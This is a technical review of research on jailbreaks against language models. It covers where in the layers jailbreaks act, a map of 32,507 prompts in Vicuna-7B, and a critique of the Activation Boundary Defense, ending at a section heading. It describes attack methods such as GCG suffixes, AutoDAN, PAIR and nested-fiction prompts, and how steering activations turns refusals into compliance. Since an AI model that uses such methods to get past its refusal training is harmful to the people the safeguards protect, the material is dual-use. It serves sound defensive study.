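# Jailbreaks, the safety boundary in model activations, and Activation Boundary Defense

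## What a jailbreak is, and the dispute over where in the model it acts

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2024) proposes that jailbreaks work by moving the model's internal state out of a closed region containing the states produced by plain harmful requests, which the model refuses. It calls the surface of this region the safety boundary, and proposes that the move is strongest in the low and middle layers. The paper's defense, Activation Boundary Defense (ABD), moves the state back inside the region so that the model refuses again.

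Researchers disagreed through much of 2024 about where in a model a jailbreak acts. Gao and colleagues proposed the safety boundary partly to settle that dispute.

### Layers, activations and the last token

A language model cuts its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a small neural network known as an MLP, which works on each token by itself. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, write the step as an addition:

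hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ₋₁ is the vector from the previous layer, aₗ is the output of attention, and mₗ is the output of the MLP. After the final layer, the model turns the last token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, draws the next token from those scores, and repeats the process with that token added to the text.

The vector hₗ is the activation at layer l. Gao and colleagues did most of their work on Vicuna-7B, an open model with 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Each activation in it consists of 4,096 numbers. The low, middle and deep layers are those early, central and late in the computation, with no agreed cutoffs between them.

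Nearly all the work in this dispute looks at the activation of the last token in the prompt, because only that position can hold information from the whole prompt. Attention in these models lets a token draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, and the model computes the first word of its answer from the last position. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Antidote*, also found that benign and harmful prompts differ most clearly there.

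Harmful and benign prompts may differ at the last token because the model is about to refuse the harmful ones, not because it represents them as harmful. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) cite a finding by Arditi and co-authors that the activation at the end of an instruction already encodes whether the model will refuse. Ball and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis of harmfulness with activations averaged over all tokens. Gao and colleagues use only the last token.

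### Refusal training and the attacks

A model's initial training on large amounts of text does not teach it to refuse. Developers train it to do so later, often with reinforcement learning, in which people or other models rate sample answers and the model learns to produce the kind that scores well. A refusal usually opens with an apology or a disclaimer, and a helpful answer with a word of agreement. *EEG-Defender* (Zhao, Dou and Huang, 2024) notes that this first token influences the whole response, and several attacks target it.

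The training holds much better in some models than in others. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to grade models' answers to harmful prompts. By that grading, Llama-2-7B complied with none of the plain prompts and about 5% of the jailbreak prompts, while Vicuna-7B v1.5 complied with 11% of the plain prompts and 65% of the jailbreak prompts. Gao and colleagues chose Vicuna-7B v1.3 because it identifies harmful content but is still easy to jailbreak.

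The study uses eight attack methods. It maps the activations of jailbreak prompts from seven of them and uses the eighth, DeepInception, only to test the defense.

| Attack | Kind of prompt it produces |
|---|---|
| GCG-Individual | The request plus a string of characters with no readable meaning, computed for that one request |
| GCG-Universal | The same kind of string, but a single one that serves many requests |
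| COLD-Suffix | The request plus an ending found by optimization, with an eye to stealth |
| AutoDAN | Readable text that a genetic algorithm has evolved |
| PAIR | A rewording that a second language model revises over several rounds |
| AdvPrompter | Text from a second language model that generates attacks |
| ArtPrompt | A prompt containing pictures made of typed characters |
| DeepInception | A fictional scene with further scenes nested inside it |

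### How the study counts refusals

Gao and colleagues search each answer for phrases from a fixed list of 18, among them "Sorry", "I cannot", "As an" and "I'm just". The defense success rate (DSR) is the share of harmful or jailbreak prompts whose answer contains at least one of them:

DSR = answers containing a refusal phrase ÷ prompts given to the model

A high DSR is good for the defender. The models wrote at most 128 tokens per answer, roughly a hundred words.

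Keyword matching takes little compute, but it is crude. It counts an answer as a refusal if it contains the words "As an example", or if it apologizes and then complies. Zhou and colleagues rejected the method for this reason, and they print an answer in which Vicuna-7B first declines to condone the request and then lists the steps. He and colleagues found enough such answers to give them their own label, "Refusal First". With a limit of 128 tokens, the text may stop before the compliance begins, and then a better judge would miss it too.

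Keyword matching can also overcount successful attacks, because it counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, even if the answer is gibberish or merely repeats the question. *Revisiting Jailbreaking for Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) scored the same answers by several methods, using AdvBench, a common set of 520 harmful requests. With no attack applied, keyword matching classed 49% of Mistral-7B's answers as harmful, while GPT-4, with people screening its judgments, classed 24% as harmful. The two methods gave the same count for Llama-2-7B, which refuses almost everything.

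The DSR is least reliable when researchers alter activations directly, because this can damage the model's output. When Ball and colleagues steered a model with a random vector, some answers broke off after a few words. Searching for refusal phrases doesn't distinguish these truncated answers from compliance.

### Which layers matter

Gao and colleagues cite He and colleagues for the view that the low layers are essential. He and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that learn to tell harmful from safe prompts by their activations. They drew 400 prompts from AdvBench and a set of safe counterparts (for example, how to protect personal information instead of how to steal it), trained probes at every layer on 70% of them, and ran prompts from seven attacks through the probes. In about the first 10 layers, the probes classed most jailbreak prompts as safe. In about the last 10, the results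 differed by attack. On Llama-2-7B, the probes still classed DeepInception prompts as safe but classed AutoDAN and PAIR prompts as harmful.

This finding concerns how jailbreak prompts register in the low layers, but the same authors locate refusal itself in later layers. When they measured which components of Llama-2-7B push the output towards "Sorry" and away from "Sure", they found little contribution before about layer 20, and the attention component that contributes most to refusal is in layer 21. Both results are open to question. The probes approach 99% accuracy on ordinary prompts only from about layer 10, so they are less reliable in the low layers, which the first finding is about. The component measure counts only direct contributions to the output, so a low layer that acts through later ones scores close to zero.

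Zhou and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion about the low layers. They trained classifiers to sort activations as normal, harmful or jailbreak. On Vicuna-7B, a simple linear classifier was right 86% of the time at layer 0 and 99% by layer 4. They infer that jailbreaks leave this early sorting intact and instead disrupt the middle layers, around 16 to 24, where refusal training has linked harmful inputs to words of rejection. To test this, they replaced one activation at layer 23 with one from a harmless prompt. Vicuna-7B then complied with 79% of plain harmful requests, up from 11%. On Llama-2-7B the same swap raised the figure from zero to under 2%, so their account has much better support on Vicuna-7B, the weakly trained model. Gao and colleagues list this paper under the middle layers in one passage, which matches its conclusion, but under the low and middle layers in another.

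The disagreement about the low layers may come more from the classifiers than from the models. A two-class probe can only label a jailbreak prompt safe or harmful, but a classifier with a third class for jailbreaks can identify one by style alone, because a string of odd characters or a story within a story looks different from a plain request of either kind. High accuracy on the three-class test therefore doesn't show that the low layers represent jailbreak prompts as harmful.

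The case for the deep layers comes from Li and colleagues. They identified features of the activations that differ consistently between harmful and benign requests, named them safety patterns, and weakened them in one band of layers at a time. Doing this in the first half of Llama-2-7B hardly affected refusal, while doing it in the second half removed nearly all of it. But they ran the test on plain harmful requests, so it shows where someone with access to the model's internals can switch refusal off. A jailbreak prompt may act in different layers. Their second half also includes most of the layers that Zhou and colleagues call the middle, so part of the disagreement is over what to call the same layers.

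Later work has not settled the question. *CodeMimicry* (2026) analyzes Llama-3-8B with 50 prompts of each type and reports that refused prompts separate from the others at layer 16 and beyond.

### Drift or sudden change

Researchers also disagree about how an attack's effect changes across the layers. Zhao and colleagues describe a gradual shift. They plotted the activations of 60 benign, 60 harmful and 60 jailbreak prompts. The jailbreak activations were close to the harmful ones at layer 6, slightly nearer the benign ones at layer 12, and nearer still at layers 28 and 32. Even at layer 32, they did not merge with the benign group. On Vicuna they lay around the line between benign and harmful, and on Llama-2 they were scattered across the whole space.

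Zhao and colleagues also ran a larger test on 5,082 prompts that people had typed into an online demonstration of Vicuna, 384 of them harmful. They trained classifiers on the benign prompts and the harmful ones that the model refused, then tested them on the harmful ones that it had not refused. Accuracy exceeded 80% up to layer 12 and was much lower in the later layers. This contradicts He and colleagues, whose probes classified most jailbreak prompts as safe in the same low layers. But Zhao and colleagues tested prompts from ordinary users rather than the output of GCG or AutoDAN, and their benign prompts were everyday chat, whereas He and colleagues used close paraphrases of the harmful ones. Everyday chat differs from harmful requests in topic and wording, and a classifier at a low layer could well rely on those differences.

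Gao and colleagues contrast the drift with what they call an "abrupt" change in the deeper layers, which they attribute to Shen and colleagues. Shen and colleagues report that at layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B, benign and harmful prompts are mixed together while PAIR and GCG prompts form separate clusters, which they suggest is due to style and syntax. In deeper layers, the attack prompts lie between the benign and harmful groups. Shen and colleagues describe a transition from harmful towards benign, which is close to what Zhao and colleagues found in that part of the model, so the two papers differ mainly on the low layers. The evidence is also imprecise, because Shen and colleagues read these positions off a t-SNE plot, which reduces the data to two dimensions and keeps near neighbors together but distorts larger distances. A point that appears to lie between two clusters on the plot may not lie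 between them in the full space.

Ball and colleagues studied what jailbreaks change in a model's activations, regardless of layer. They collected 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests, and computed a harmfulness direction as the average difference between activations for harmful requests and for harmless rewrites of them. They used the similarity of a prompt's activation to this direction to measure how strongly the model represents the prompt as harmful. Effective jailbreaks lowered this similarity in most of the four models. But the size of the drop had no clear relation to how often a jailbreak succeeded, which suggests that the drop is not the whole mechanism.

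Another result from Ball and colleagues suggests that different types of jailbreak have something in common. They computed the typical change in activation that each type causes and subtracted it while the model was answering jailbreak prompts of other types. Subtracting the GCG change stopped all the previously successful attacks in their test on the three models where they tried it. When they subtracted a random vector of the same length instead, between 57% and 66% of the attacks still worked. They worked mainly at a middle layer they had picked in advance, so their results don't show whether jailbreaks act in the low, middle or deep layers.

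Gao and colleagues attribute the contradictions to small samples, typically about 100 prompts, and they re-ran several of the earlier analyses with more data. Their criticism is fair for plots of 60 prompts per type, but it doesn't apply to the classifier test of Zhao and colleagues, which used thousands. More data also wouldn't reconcile the findings of Li and colleagues with those of He and colleagues, because one team removed refusal inside the model and the other classified jailbreak prompts. Gao and colleagues partly concede this when they attribute the disagreement over layers mainly to "varying perspectives".

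## Where jailbreak prompts land: the map of 32,507 prompts and the random-shift test

Earlier work used small samples, so Gao and colleagues recorded the activations of 32,507 prompts in Vicuna-7B v1.3, the only model they mapped. Of these, 20,000 were benign instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset of everyday requests, and 8,556 were harmful prompts from AdvBench and the datasets in the RedEval collection. The other 3,951 were jailbreak prompts that seven attack methods produced from AdvBench requests.

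The harmful and jailbreak prompts differ in their underlying requests as well as in the use of an attack. Every jailbreak prompt comes from the 520 requests in AdvBench, which can make up at most about 6% of the harmful prompts. Some of the distance between the two groups may therefore reflect the topics and phrasing of AdvBench. The jailbreak prompts also repeat the same requests. AdvPrompter alone contributed 1,872 prompts, several for each request. A cleaner design would compare each request with its own jailbreak version.

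Any flat map of activations with 4,096 numbers each loses information. Gao and colleagues used multidimensional scaling (MDS), which places prompts so that the distances between them match the distances between their activations as closely as possible. They had a sound reason to reject t-SNE, which distorts the overall layout. They also rejected principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most, because they said it assumes a straight line can separate the groups. PCA doesn't assume this, since it doesn't use the group labels at all. Classical MDS, applied to ordinary straight-line distances, gives the same map as PCA.

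### Earlier pictures with more data

Before drawing their own map, Gao and colleagues re-ran three earlier analyses, first at the original sample size and then with more prompts. Adding prompts changed the results of all three.

| Earlier work | Layer and method | Small sample | Larger sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Layer 0, PCA | 100 per type: a line separates benign from harmful, and most jailbreak prompts fall on the benign side | 5,000 benign and 5,000 harmful: about half the jailbreak prompts align with the harmful ones, and no straight line separates the groups |
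| Zhao and colleagues | Layer 27, PCA | 60 per type: jailbreak prompts lie close to benign ones | 500 per type: jailbreak prompts lie apart from both groups |
| Shen and colleagues | Layer 14, t-SNE | 60 per type: jailbreak prompts lie between the groups | 500 per type: jailbreak prompts gather on the harmful side |

These changes don't show that sample size caused the disagreements, because the larger samples can also contain different kinds of prompts. For example, He and colleagues took all their harmful prompts from AdvBench, which contains far fewer than 5,000. A new PCA plot also doesn't overturn their probe results.

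### The map and the inclusion ratio

On the MDS map, harmful and benign activations overlap in most layers, and Gao and colleagues conclude that no linear boundary separates them. The jailbreak activations leave the harmful cluster in the low layers, where they scatter widely, and stay outside it through most of the model. They lie nearer the benign activations in the middle layers, then gather together in the deep layers and partly overlap the harmful region again. Gao and colleagues judge the shift largest in the low and middle layers. Their description of the middle layers is hard to reconcile with their re-run at layer 14, where the jailbreak prompts gathered on the harmful side.

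The overlap between harmful and benign prompts is a problem for the theory. If a position inside the harmful region were enough to cause refusal, the model would refuse the benign prompts that land there, but it answers them. The overlap may exist only on the map, because reducing 4,096 dimensions to two can make separate groups overlap. Two sheets of paper held one above the other also overlap when seen from above, even though a flat plane separates them. But in that case the map gives no reason to reject a linear boundary. Gao and colleagues had enough data, with 28,556 benign and harmful prompts, to test for a linear boundary directly by training a linear classifier on the full activations at every layer.

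The other solution is to read the theory more modestly. Gao and colleagues write that outside the boundary the model becomes "less sensitive to harmful information". On this reading, the region is where the model can detect harmful content, and a benign prompt inside it has none to detect. This is consistent with the overlap, but it means that refusal depends on something in the activation besides whether it lies inside the region.

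To put a number on the shift, Gao and colleagues drew a ball around the center of the harmful activations at each layer, just large enough to hold 80% of them. The inclusion ratio is the share of jailbreak activations that fall inside the ball:

ρₗ = (number of jailbreak activations with ‖hₗ − cₗ‖ ≤ Rₗ) ÷ (number of jailbreak activations)

Here cₗ is the center of the ball at layer l, Rₗ is its radius, and the double bars stand for ordinary distance. Without the defense, the ratio stays below 0.4 for jailbreak prompts. It is 0.8 for plain harmful prompts by construction, so jailbreak prompts fall inside the ball less than half as often.

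This measurement uses the full activation, so it avoids the weakness of the map. But the harmful cluster may not be round, and a ball that fits it badly could include many benign prompts. Gao and colleagues don't report an inclusion ratio for benign prompts, which would show how well the ball separates them from harmful ones. A low ratio for jailbreak prompts also doesn't favor a closed boundary over a flat one, because a prompt that crosses a flat boundary also moves away from the harmful center.

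### How many of the jailbreak prompts worked

Gao and colleagues' own numbers suggest that most of the jailbreak prompts on the map failed, although the paper describes them as succeeding in drawing out harmful answers. In a later test, the paper reports the defense success rate (DSR) of Vicuna-7B without any defense for six of the seven attacks. Multiplying each rate by the number of that attack's prompts on the map gives a whole number of refusals, to within rounding. For GCG-Universal, 87.5% of 312 prompts is 273 refusals.

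| Attack | Prompts on the map | DSR without defense | Implied refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPrompter | 1,872 | 82.05% | 1,536 |
| AutoDAN | 520 | 2.50% | 13 |
| COLD-Suffix | 436 | 59.86% | 261 |
| GCG-Individual | 340 | 5.29% | 18 |
| GCG-Universal | 312 | 87.50% | 273 |
| PAIR | 110 | 28.18% | 31 |
| Total | 3,590 | 59.4% | 2,132 |

The paper gives no rate for the 361 ArtPrompt prompts. The test probably used the same prompts as the map, because the counts match and that would be hard to explain otherwise. The paper says the test covered all 520 AdvBench prompts, but no whole number of refusals out of 520 gives 28.18%, while 31 out of 110 does. Keyword matching may have counted some answers as refusals even though they went on to comply, so the true number of refusals could be lower.

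If the inference is right, the map mainly shows where prompts land after an attack method has rewritten them, whether or not the attack works. The model refused 82% of the prompts from AdvPrompter, the largest group. If fewer than 40% of them lie inside the ball, as the inclusion ratio suggests, then at least 42% lie outside it and were still refused. The ball may be smaller than the real boundary, which would explain these refusals, since it leaves out a fifth of the plain harmful prompts. But then the inclusion ratio can't show that jailbreak prompts have crossed the boundary.

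A better test would sort attacks by outcome and look for the layer where successes and failures separate. *NeuroBreak* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a visual tool that does this and tries it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with prompts from five attack methods. A security researcher who used the tool to study AutoDAN prompts found little difference between successes and failures in the early layers and a clear split in the middle ones, and identified layer 11 as the turning point. Disabling one group of neurons in that layer moved prompts towards the boundary between safe and harmful, so the layer seems to contribute to the split. This was one person's reading of one attack on a different model, but it suggests that whatever distinguishes jailbreak prompts in the low layers may have little to do with whether they succeed.

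Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) give further evidence for this in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*. They trained simple classifiers to tell jailbreak prompts from benign ones at each layer of eight models, after compressing the activations to 20 factors. The classifiers did well from the early layers on, including in the three base models. Base models have not been trained to refuse, so a jailbreak has no learned refusal to escape, and the early difference in those models must come from the prompts themselves. The jailbreak prompts were mostly role-play and instructions to ignore the rules, with none from GCG or PAIR. Kadali and Papalexakis warn that a layer where jailbreak and benign prompts separate well does not necessarily cause the jailbreak.

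### Random shifts and the most vulnerable distance

A map of activations can't show what happens to refusal when an activation moves. To find out, Gao and colleagues took harmful prompts and, at one layer, added a step of length r in a random direction û:

hₗ ← hₗ + r·û

They treat this random activation shifting as an approximation of a jailbreak. With no shift, the DSR was above 99%. As r grew it fell at all four of the layers they plot, sharply over one range of distances and more gently elsewhere. At layer 0 the sharp fall came between r = 10 and r = 20. Gao and colleagues take the sharp fall as a sign of a boundary, and define the most vulnerable distance (MVD) as the shift at which the DSR falls fastest:

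MVD = argminᵣ d(DSR)/dr

The slope is negative where the DSR falls, so the DSR falls fastest where the slope is at its minimum. The distance increases with depth. Gao and colleagues conclude that the safety boundary is smallest in the low and middle layers, where a jailbreak needs to shift the activations least.

The test can help distinguish a closed boundary from a flat one. If a single flat boundary separated refusal from compliance, about half of all random directions would lead away from it, so random shifts of any size would leave at least half of the refusals in place. A DSR far below 50% would therefore be evidence against a flat boundary, as long as the model was still producing sensible answers.

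That proviso is hard to meet. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given direction, so a random step of length 20 moves the activation only about 20 ÷ √4,096, or 0.3, along the line from harmful to benign. Nearly all of the step takes it away from both harmful and benign activations, into parts of the space that ordinary prompts may never reach. The model may stop refusing there because its text generation is failing in general. An attacker, by contrast, searches for changes that produce a fluent, compliant answer. In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that certain directions turn refusal into an answer while the model still represents the request as harmful. If so, distance alone is a poor guide.

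The sample answers that Gao and colleagues print show signs of this damage. All four respond to one request, for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities, with the shift at layer 1:

| Shift r | Answer | Their label |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A standard apology and refusal | Not jailbroken |
| 30 | Agreement in a casual tone, starting in lower case | Jailbroken |
| 80 | A fragment that starts with a comma and declines | Not jailbroken |
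| 100 | The opening slide of a presentation on the subject | Jailbroken |

The answer at r = 80 starts in the middle of a sentence. It refuses with "I am not able to", which is not on the list of refusal phrases, so it would count as a successful attack in the DSR unless a listed phrase follows. The order of the results is also odd for a closed region, because a prompt that has left a simple, rounded region at r = 30 should still be outside it at r = 80 if it keeps going in the same direction. But the directions may have differed between answers, and four answers to one request are weak evidence.

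Gao and colleagues noticed these oddities. They describe the boundary as implicit, because a large shift does not always get past refusal, and suggest that jailbreaks may be more likely when answers have an unusual style. They also state that the boundary is "not directly measurable" and offer the MVD only as an approximation. But any falling curve has a steepest point, so an MVD exists whether or not there is a boundary. They report no control that shifts benign prompts by the same distances, which would show where ordinary answers start to break down.

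The MVD may grow with depth for a simpler reason. Activations get longer as they pass through a model, because each layer adds its output to what is already there. In GPT-2 XL, an older model, the length grows by about 4.5% per layer on average. At that rate, an activation at layer 31 would be almost four times as long as one at layer 0, and a shift of 15 at layer 0 would correspond to one of nearly 60 at layer 31. Vicuna's rate may differ, but the relative size of the shift matters there too, because Vicuna's layers rescale their input to a standard size before working on it. A shift at layer 0 also passes through 31 more layers, each of which can amplify it, while one near the end passes through very few. The MVD would therefore probably rise with depth even if the model were equally easy to push out of refusal at every layer. Dividing each shift by the typical length of an activation at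 that layer would remove the effect of activation length. Without that correction, the result only weakly supports the claim that the low and middle layers are the most vulnerable.

### Later evidence on linearity and layers

Later research has not confirmed that linear boundaries fail. For *NeuroBreak*, Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes on 3,600 prompts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On 400 other prompts, the probes recognized harmfulness with 76% accuracy in the shallow layers and up to 93% in later ones. In the later layers, a straight boundary therefore classifies most prompts correctly, at least in this test set. *AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) builds on earlier findings that refusal is "not entirely linear". Its detector combines a linear refusal direction with classifiers that can draw curved boundaries, trained at every layer and at eight token positions. The detector lowered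 the success of most attacks on the models tested, but because it uses both kinds of signal, this result doesn't show how much the curved boundaries contribute.

Harmless prompts that sound dangerous are a harder test of linearity. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, argue that such prompts land among the harmful ones and defeat detectors that rely on a linear split. Their results give this mixed support. When they replaced ordinary benign prompts with dangerous-sounding ones, the false alarm rate of a small neural network that reads the last layer rose from 5% to 32%, even though it can draw a curved boundary. The rate for HiddenDetect, which only measures how closely an activation matches a single refusal direction, rose from 5% to 6%.

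The same paper follows prompts through the layers by checking whether their nearest neighbors are benign or harmful. AutoDAN prompts were closer to harmful ones at about layers 16 to 20 and moved towards benign ones after about layer 22, and some prompts moved back and forth between the two. This pattern fits the layer-14 re-run by Gao and colleagues better than their map, where jailbreak prompts approach the benign ones in the middle layers and partly return to the harmful region in the deep layers. It also conflicts with the idea that a jailbreak leaves the harmful region early and stays out. Zhang, Zhao and their co-authors add that the most informative layers vary between models, and even between prompts in the same model, which is a reason not to generalize from a map of Vicuna-7B alone.

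Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, searched for the parts of a model that refusal depends on. They split each layer's computation into many small features and selected 50 per model that were more active on refused prompts than on benign ones. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, all 50 were in layers 29 to 35, and just over half were in the last layer. In Gemma-2-2B, some were as early as layer 9 of 26. For 78% to 100% of the selected features, depending on the model, switching off that feature alone turned some refusals into compliance.

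Swain and Dutta also made the paired comparison that the map of Vicuna-7B lacks. They used PAIR to reword refused prompts, keeping the request the same, until the model complied, and then compared the features before and after. In Qwen3-8B, six of the ten features they followed became less active, by between 18% and 60%. Restoring one feature rarely brought refusal back, so refusal seems to depend on many features at once. These results locate much of the refusal mechanism in the late layers, but an attack could still first take effect in the low layers, since late features depend on the output of earlier layers.

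## How Activation Boundary Defense works

Activation Boundary Defense (ABD) pulls unusually high and low activations in a few chosen layers back towards an average while the model processes a prompt. The later layers then run as usual. The model still has to produce the refusal itself, so ABD can only help a model that has already learned to refuse.

Gao and colleagues can't measure the safety boundary, so they use a simpler rule instead. They treat an activation as inside the boundary only if every one of its values lies within a regular range. This rule describes a box, whereas their inclusion ratio uses a ball. The rule considers each value separately, so it would miss a jailbreak activation that combines ordinary values in an unusual way.

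### The penalty function

The design starts from how the values in a layer are distributed. At each layer of Vicuna-7B, Gao and colleagues pooled the values of all the benign activations, each of which has 4,096, and did the same for the harmful ones. They compared each pool with a normal distribution (a bell curve) of the same mean and spread. They measured the mismatch with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1, or 0.69 with natural logarithms. They count anything below 0.1 as a good match, and report a maximum of 0.0839 and a mean of 0.0575 across the layers. Their layer-by-layer figures go slightly higher, to 0.0873 for benign prompts at layer 19, which is still below 0.1.

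They add that the match is better in the early and middle layers, which they see as support for treating those layers. Their figures show a better match only in the early layers. The divergence is about 0.04 or less up to layer 7, peaks around layers 16 to 22, and then falls. For harmful prompts, it is lower at layer 29 than at layer 12, which ABD treats.

From the bell shape, they conclude that the penalty should be symmetric around the mean and should grow faster than in proportion to the distance from it. Their function replaces each treated value x with

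x' = α·tanh(β(x − μ)) + μ

Here μ is the layer's mean, and α and β are settings that can differ between layers. The function tanh is close to its input when the input is near zero and levels off at −1 and 1, so no treated value can end up farther than α from μ.

Gao and colleagues compute μ from 400 harmful AdvBench prompts and, in the published paper, define it as a single number for each layer. Under this definition, ABD pulls an activation towards the point where all its values equal μ, which need not be the center of the harmful activations. Because μ is an average over 4,096 positions, it also carries little information specific to harmful prompts. In the preprint, Gao and colleagues use the same symbol for the center of the harmful ball, which has its own value at each position, so their actual computation may have differed from the published definition.

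The table shows the function's effect on four values when μ = 0. The search for good settings starts with the first pair.

| Input x | α = 1, β = 0.5 | α = 2, β = 0.5 | α = 1, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The starting settings remove extreme values, since 4 and 10 both end up close to 1. But they also halve small values, which the function was supposed to leave alone. If most of a layer's values are well below 1, the main effect of these settings is to halve the treated values.

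The function's slope at the mean, αβ, determines how it changes values near the mean. These values stay almost the same only when αβ is near 1. A smaller αβ moves them closer to the mean, and a larger one moves them farther away. With α = 1 and β = 2, for example, a value 0.1 from the mean ends up 0.20 from it. When αβ is exactly 1, the function changes a value's distance from the mean by less than 5% only within about 0.4 ÷ β of the mean. This range shrinks as β grows, from 0.8 at β = 0.5 to 0.4 at β = 1. Gao and colleagues instead describe a range that widens with β, which is right only in a limited sense. If α stays fixed and αβ is below 1, raising β brings small values closer to their originals until αβ reaches 1.

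Gao and colleagues don't report the tuned values of α and β or the spread of values in any layer, so a reader can't tell whether ABD trims a few extreme values or compresses everything it treats. A third setting, k, is the fraction of an activation's values that ABD treats. It starts at 0.5, or 2,048 of the 4,096 values in Vicuna-7B. Gao and colleagues don't explain how ABD picks these values. If it picks the most extreme ones, many ordinary values would stay unchanged whatever α and β are.

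### The search for settings

Each layer has an on/off switch (together these form the "mask") and its own α, β and k, which makes 128 settings in a model with 32 layers. Gao and colleagues tune them by Bayesian optimization, a kind of trial and error that uses the results of past trials to choose the next one. Their version, the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, begins with random trials and divides them into better and worse. It then proposes settings that are common among the better trials and rare among the worse. The search tries to maximize

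J = w·DSR + (1 − w)·(share of layers left untouched)

The DSR here covers harmful prompts under attack. Nothing in J measures the quality of answers to benign prompts, so a setting that made the model refuse everything would get the maximum score on the first term. A setting that garbled the output would score badly, because garbled text seldom contains a refusal phrase. The second term indirectly protects ordinary use to some extent, but it counts only the treated layers, not how strongly ABD changes them.

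With w = 0.8 and 32 layers, each treated layer lowers J by 0.2 ÷ 32, or about 0.006. Each trial starts with a batch of 15 prompts, so one more refusal raises J by 0.8 ÷ 15, or about 0.053, which roughly offsets treating eight more layers. The choice of prompts can therefore affect J more than a large difference in the number of layers. As a partial safeguard, whenever the DSR reaches 0.9, the search tests the setting again on a batch with ten more prompts, up to about 50.

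The search tunes ABD against a single attack, GCG-Universal, applied to the same 400 prompts that supply μ. Gao and colleagues list one optimization step for the attack's shared string, where GCG normally takes hundreds, so the attack was probably weak. In later tests, Vicuna-7B without a defense refused 87.5% of GCG-Universal prompts. If it refused the same share of the tuning prompts, treating no layers would score 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 = 0.90, and perfect refusal with two treated layers would score 0.99. That narrow range would make it hard to distinguish good settings from mediocre ones. The search also includes no readable attacks, such as AutoDAN or PAIR.

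To choose w, they ran the search on Vicuna-7B for 2,000 steps with each of four values and compared the resulting DSR on the 50 test requests.

| Setting | Plain harmful prompts | GCG-Individual | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 96% | 7% | 52% |
| w = 0.2 | 100% | 75% | 88% |
| w = 0.5 | 86% | 88% | 87% |
| w = 0.8 | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| w = 1 | 86% | 100% | 93% |

They chose 0.8 for its average and describe it as a balance between robustness and "benign performance". But both columns show refusals of harmful requests, so neither measures performance on benign prompts. The refusal rate for plain harmful prompts also jumps between 100% and 86% with no clear pattern, and at 86% the defended model refuses fewer than the undefended one. With only one reported result per value of w, chance could explain the ranking.

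### The layers chosen

Gao and colleagues ran the search on four models and name these treated layers:

| Model | Layers in the model | Treated layers named |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 32 | 5, 12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 2, 12 |
| Vicuna-13B | 40 | 2, 11, 14, 19, 26, 29 (out of nine) |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B | 24 | 5, 14 (out of three) |

In the abstract of the published paper, Gao and colleagues present this as confirmation that the low and middle layers have the greatest impact. But in the abstract on the ACL Anthology, the conference's online archive, they write that they use the search "to selectively apply the defense to the low and middle layers". On that wording, the focus on these layers is a design choice, so it doesn't confirm that they have the greatest impact.

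The starting point of the search also favors this result. The search begins with only layers 2 and 12 switched on, to avoid a "futile search". The paper names these same two layers for Llama-2, and layers 5 and 12 for Vicuna-7B. The search proposes settings that resemble its best earlier trials, and J falls with every added layer. A starting pair that works reasonably well could therefore be kept even if two deep layers would work just as well.

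The search moved furthest from the starting pair on Vicuna-13B, and Gao and colleagues point out that six of that model's nine treated layers are early or intermediate. But they count layer 29 as intermediate, and it lies about three quarters of the way through the model. Layers 0 to 29 make up 30 of the 40 layers, so nine layers chosen at random would include 6.75 of them on average. In Qwen, layers 0 to 14 make up 15 of the 24 layers, so three chosen at random would include about 1.9 of them on average, and the search chose two. Neither count is evidence that the search favors early or intermediate layers.

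A proper test would confine the search to the deep layers, or start it there, and compare the resulting DSR, but Gao and colleagues report no such run. Even a clear preference for early layers could mean either that jailbreaks act there or only that early layers may be an efficient place to intervene, since later layers can amplify an early change, as with the random shifts.

### The inclusion ratio under the defense

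To check that ABD works as designed, Gao and colleagues again measured the inclusion ratio, which is the share of jailbreak activations inside the ball around the harmful ones. With ABD, this ratio rose from below 0.4 to 1 for every type of jailbreak. They conclude that ABD brings jailbreak activations back inside the safety boundary.

Squeezing values together could produce this result for any prompt, whether or not it is a jailbreak. If ABD adjusts all 4,096 values of an activation, each ends up within α of μ. The whole activation is then within α × √4,096, or 64α, of the point where every value equals μ. If that point is inside the ball and α is small enough, every activation ends up in the ball.

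A ratio of 1 is also higher than the 0.8 that plain harmful prompts have by construction. This means the ball contains a larger share of the treated jailbreak activations than of the harmful activations they are supposed to rejoin, which suggests that the defense compresses the jailbreak activations more than it returns them to where harmful prompts normally lie.

The paper doesn't report an inclusion ratio for benign prompts under ABD, which would be the most helpful figure. Benign activations already overlap with harmful ones on the paper's map, so ABD may well push many benign activations into the ball too. If they stayed outside, ABD would be acting selectively, which would give the boundary theory real support.

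It is also unclear which layers the ratio of 1 covers. Applying ABD to layers 5 and 12 of Vicuna-7B can't change the activations at layers 0 to 4, because the model computes those first. The ratio can reach 1 at those earlier layers only if Gao and colleagues measured it with ABD applied to more than the two layers they name.

### Which prompts ABD treats

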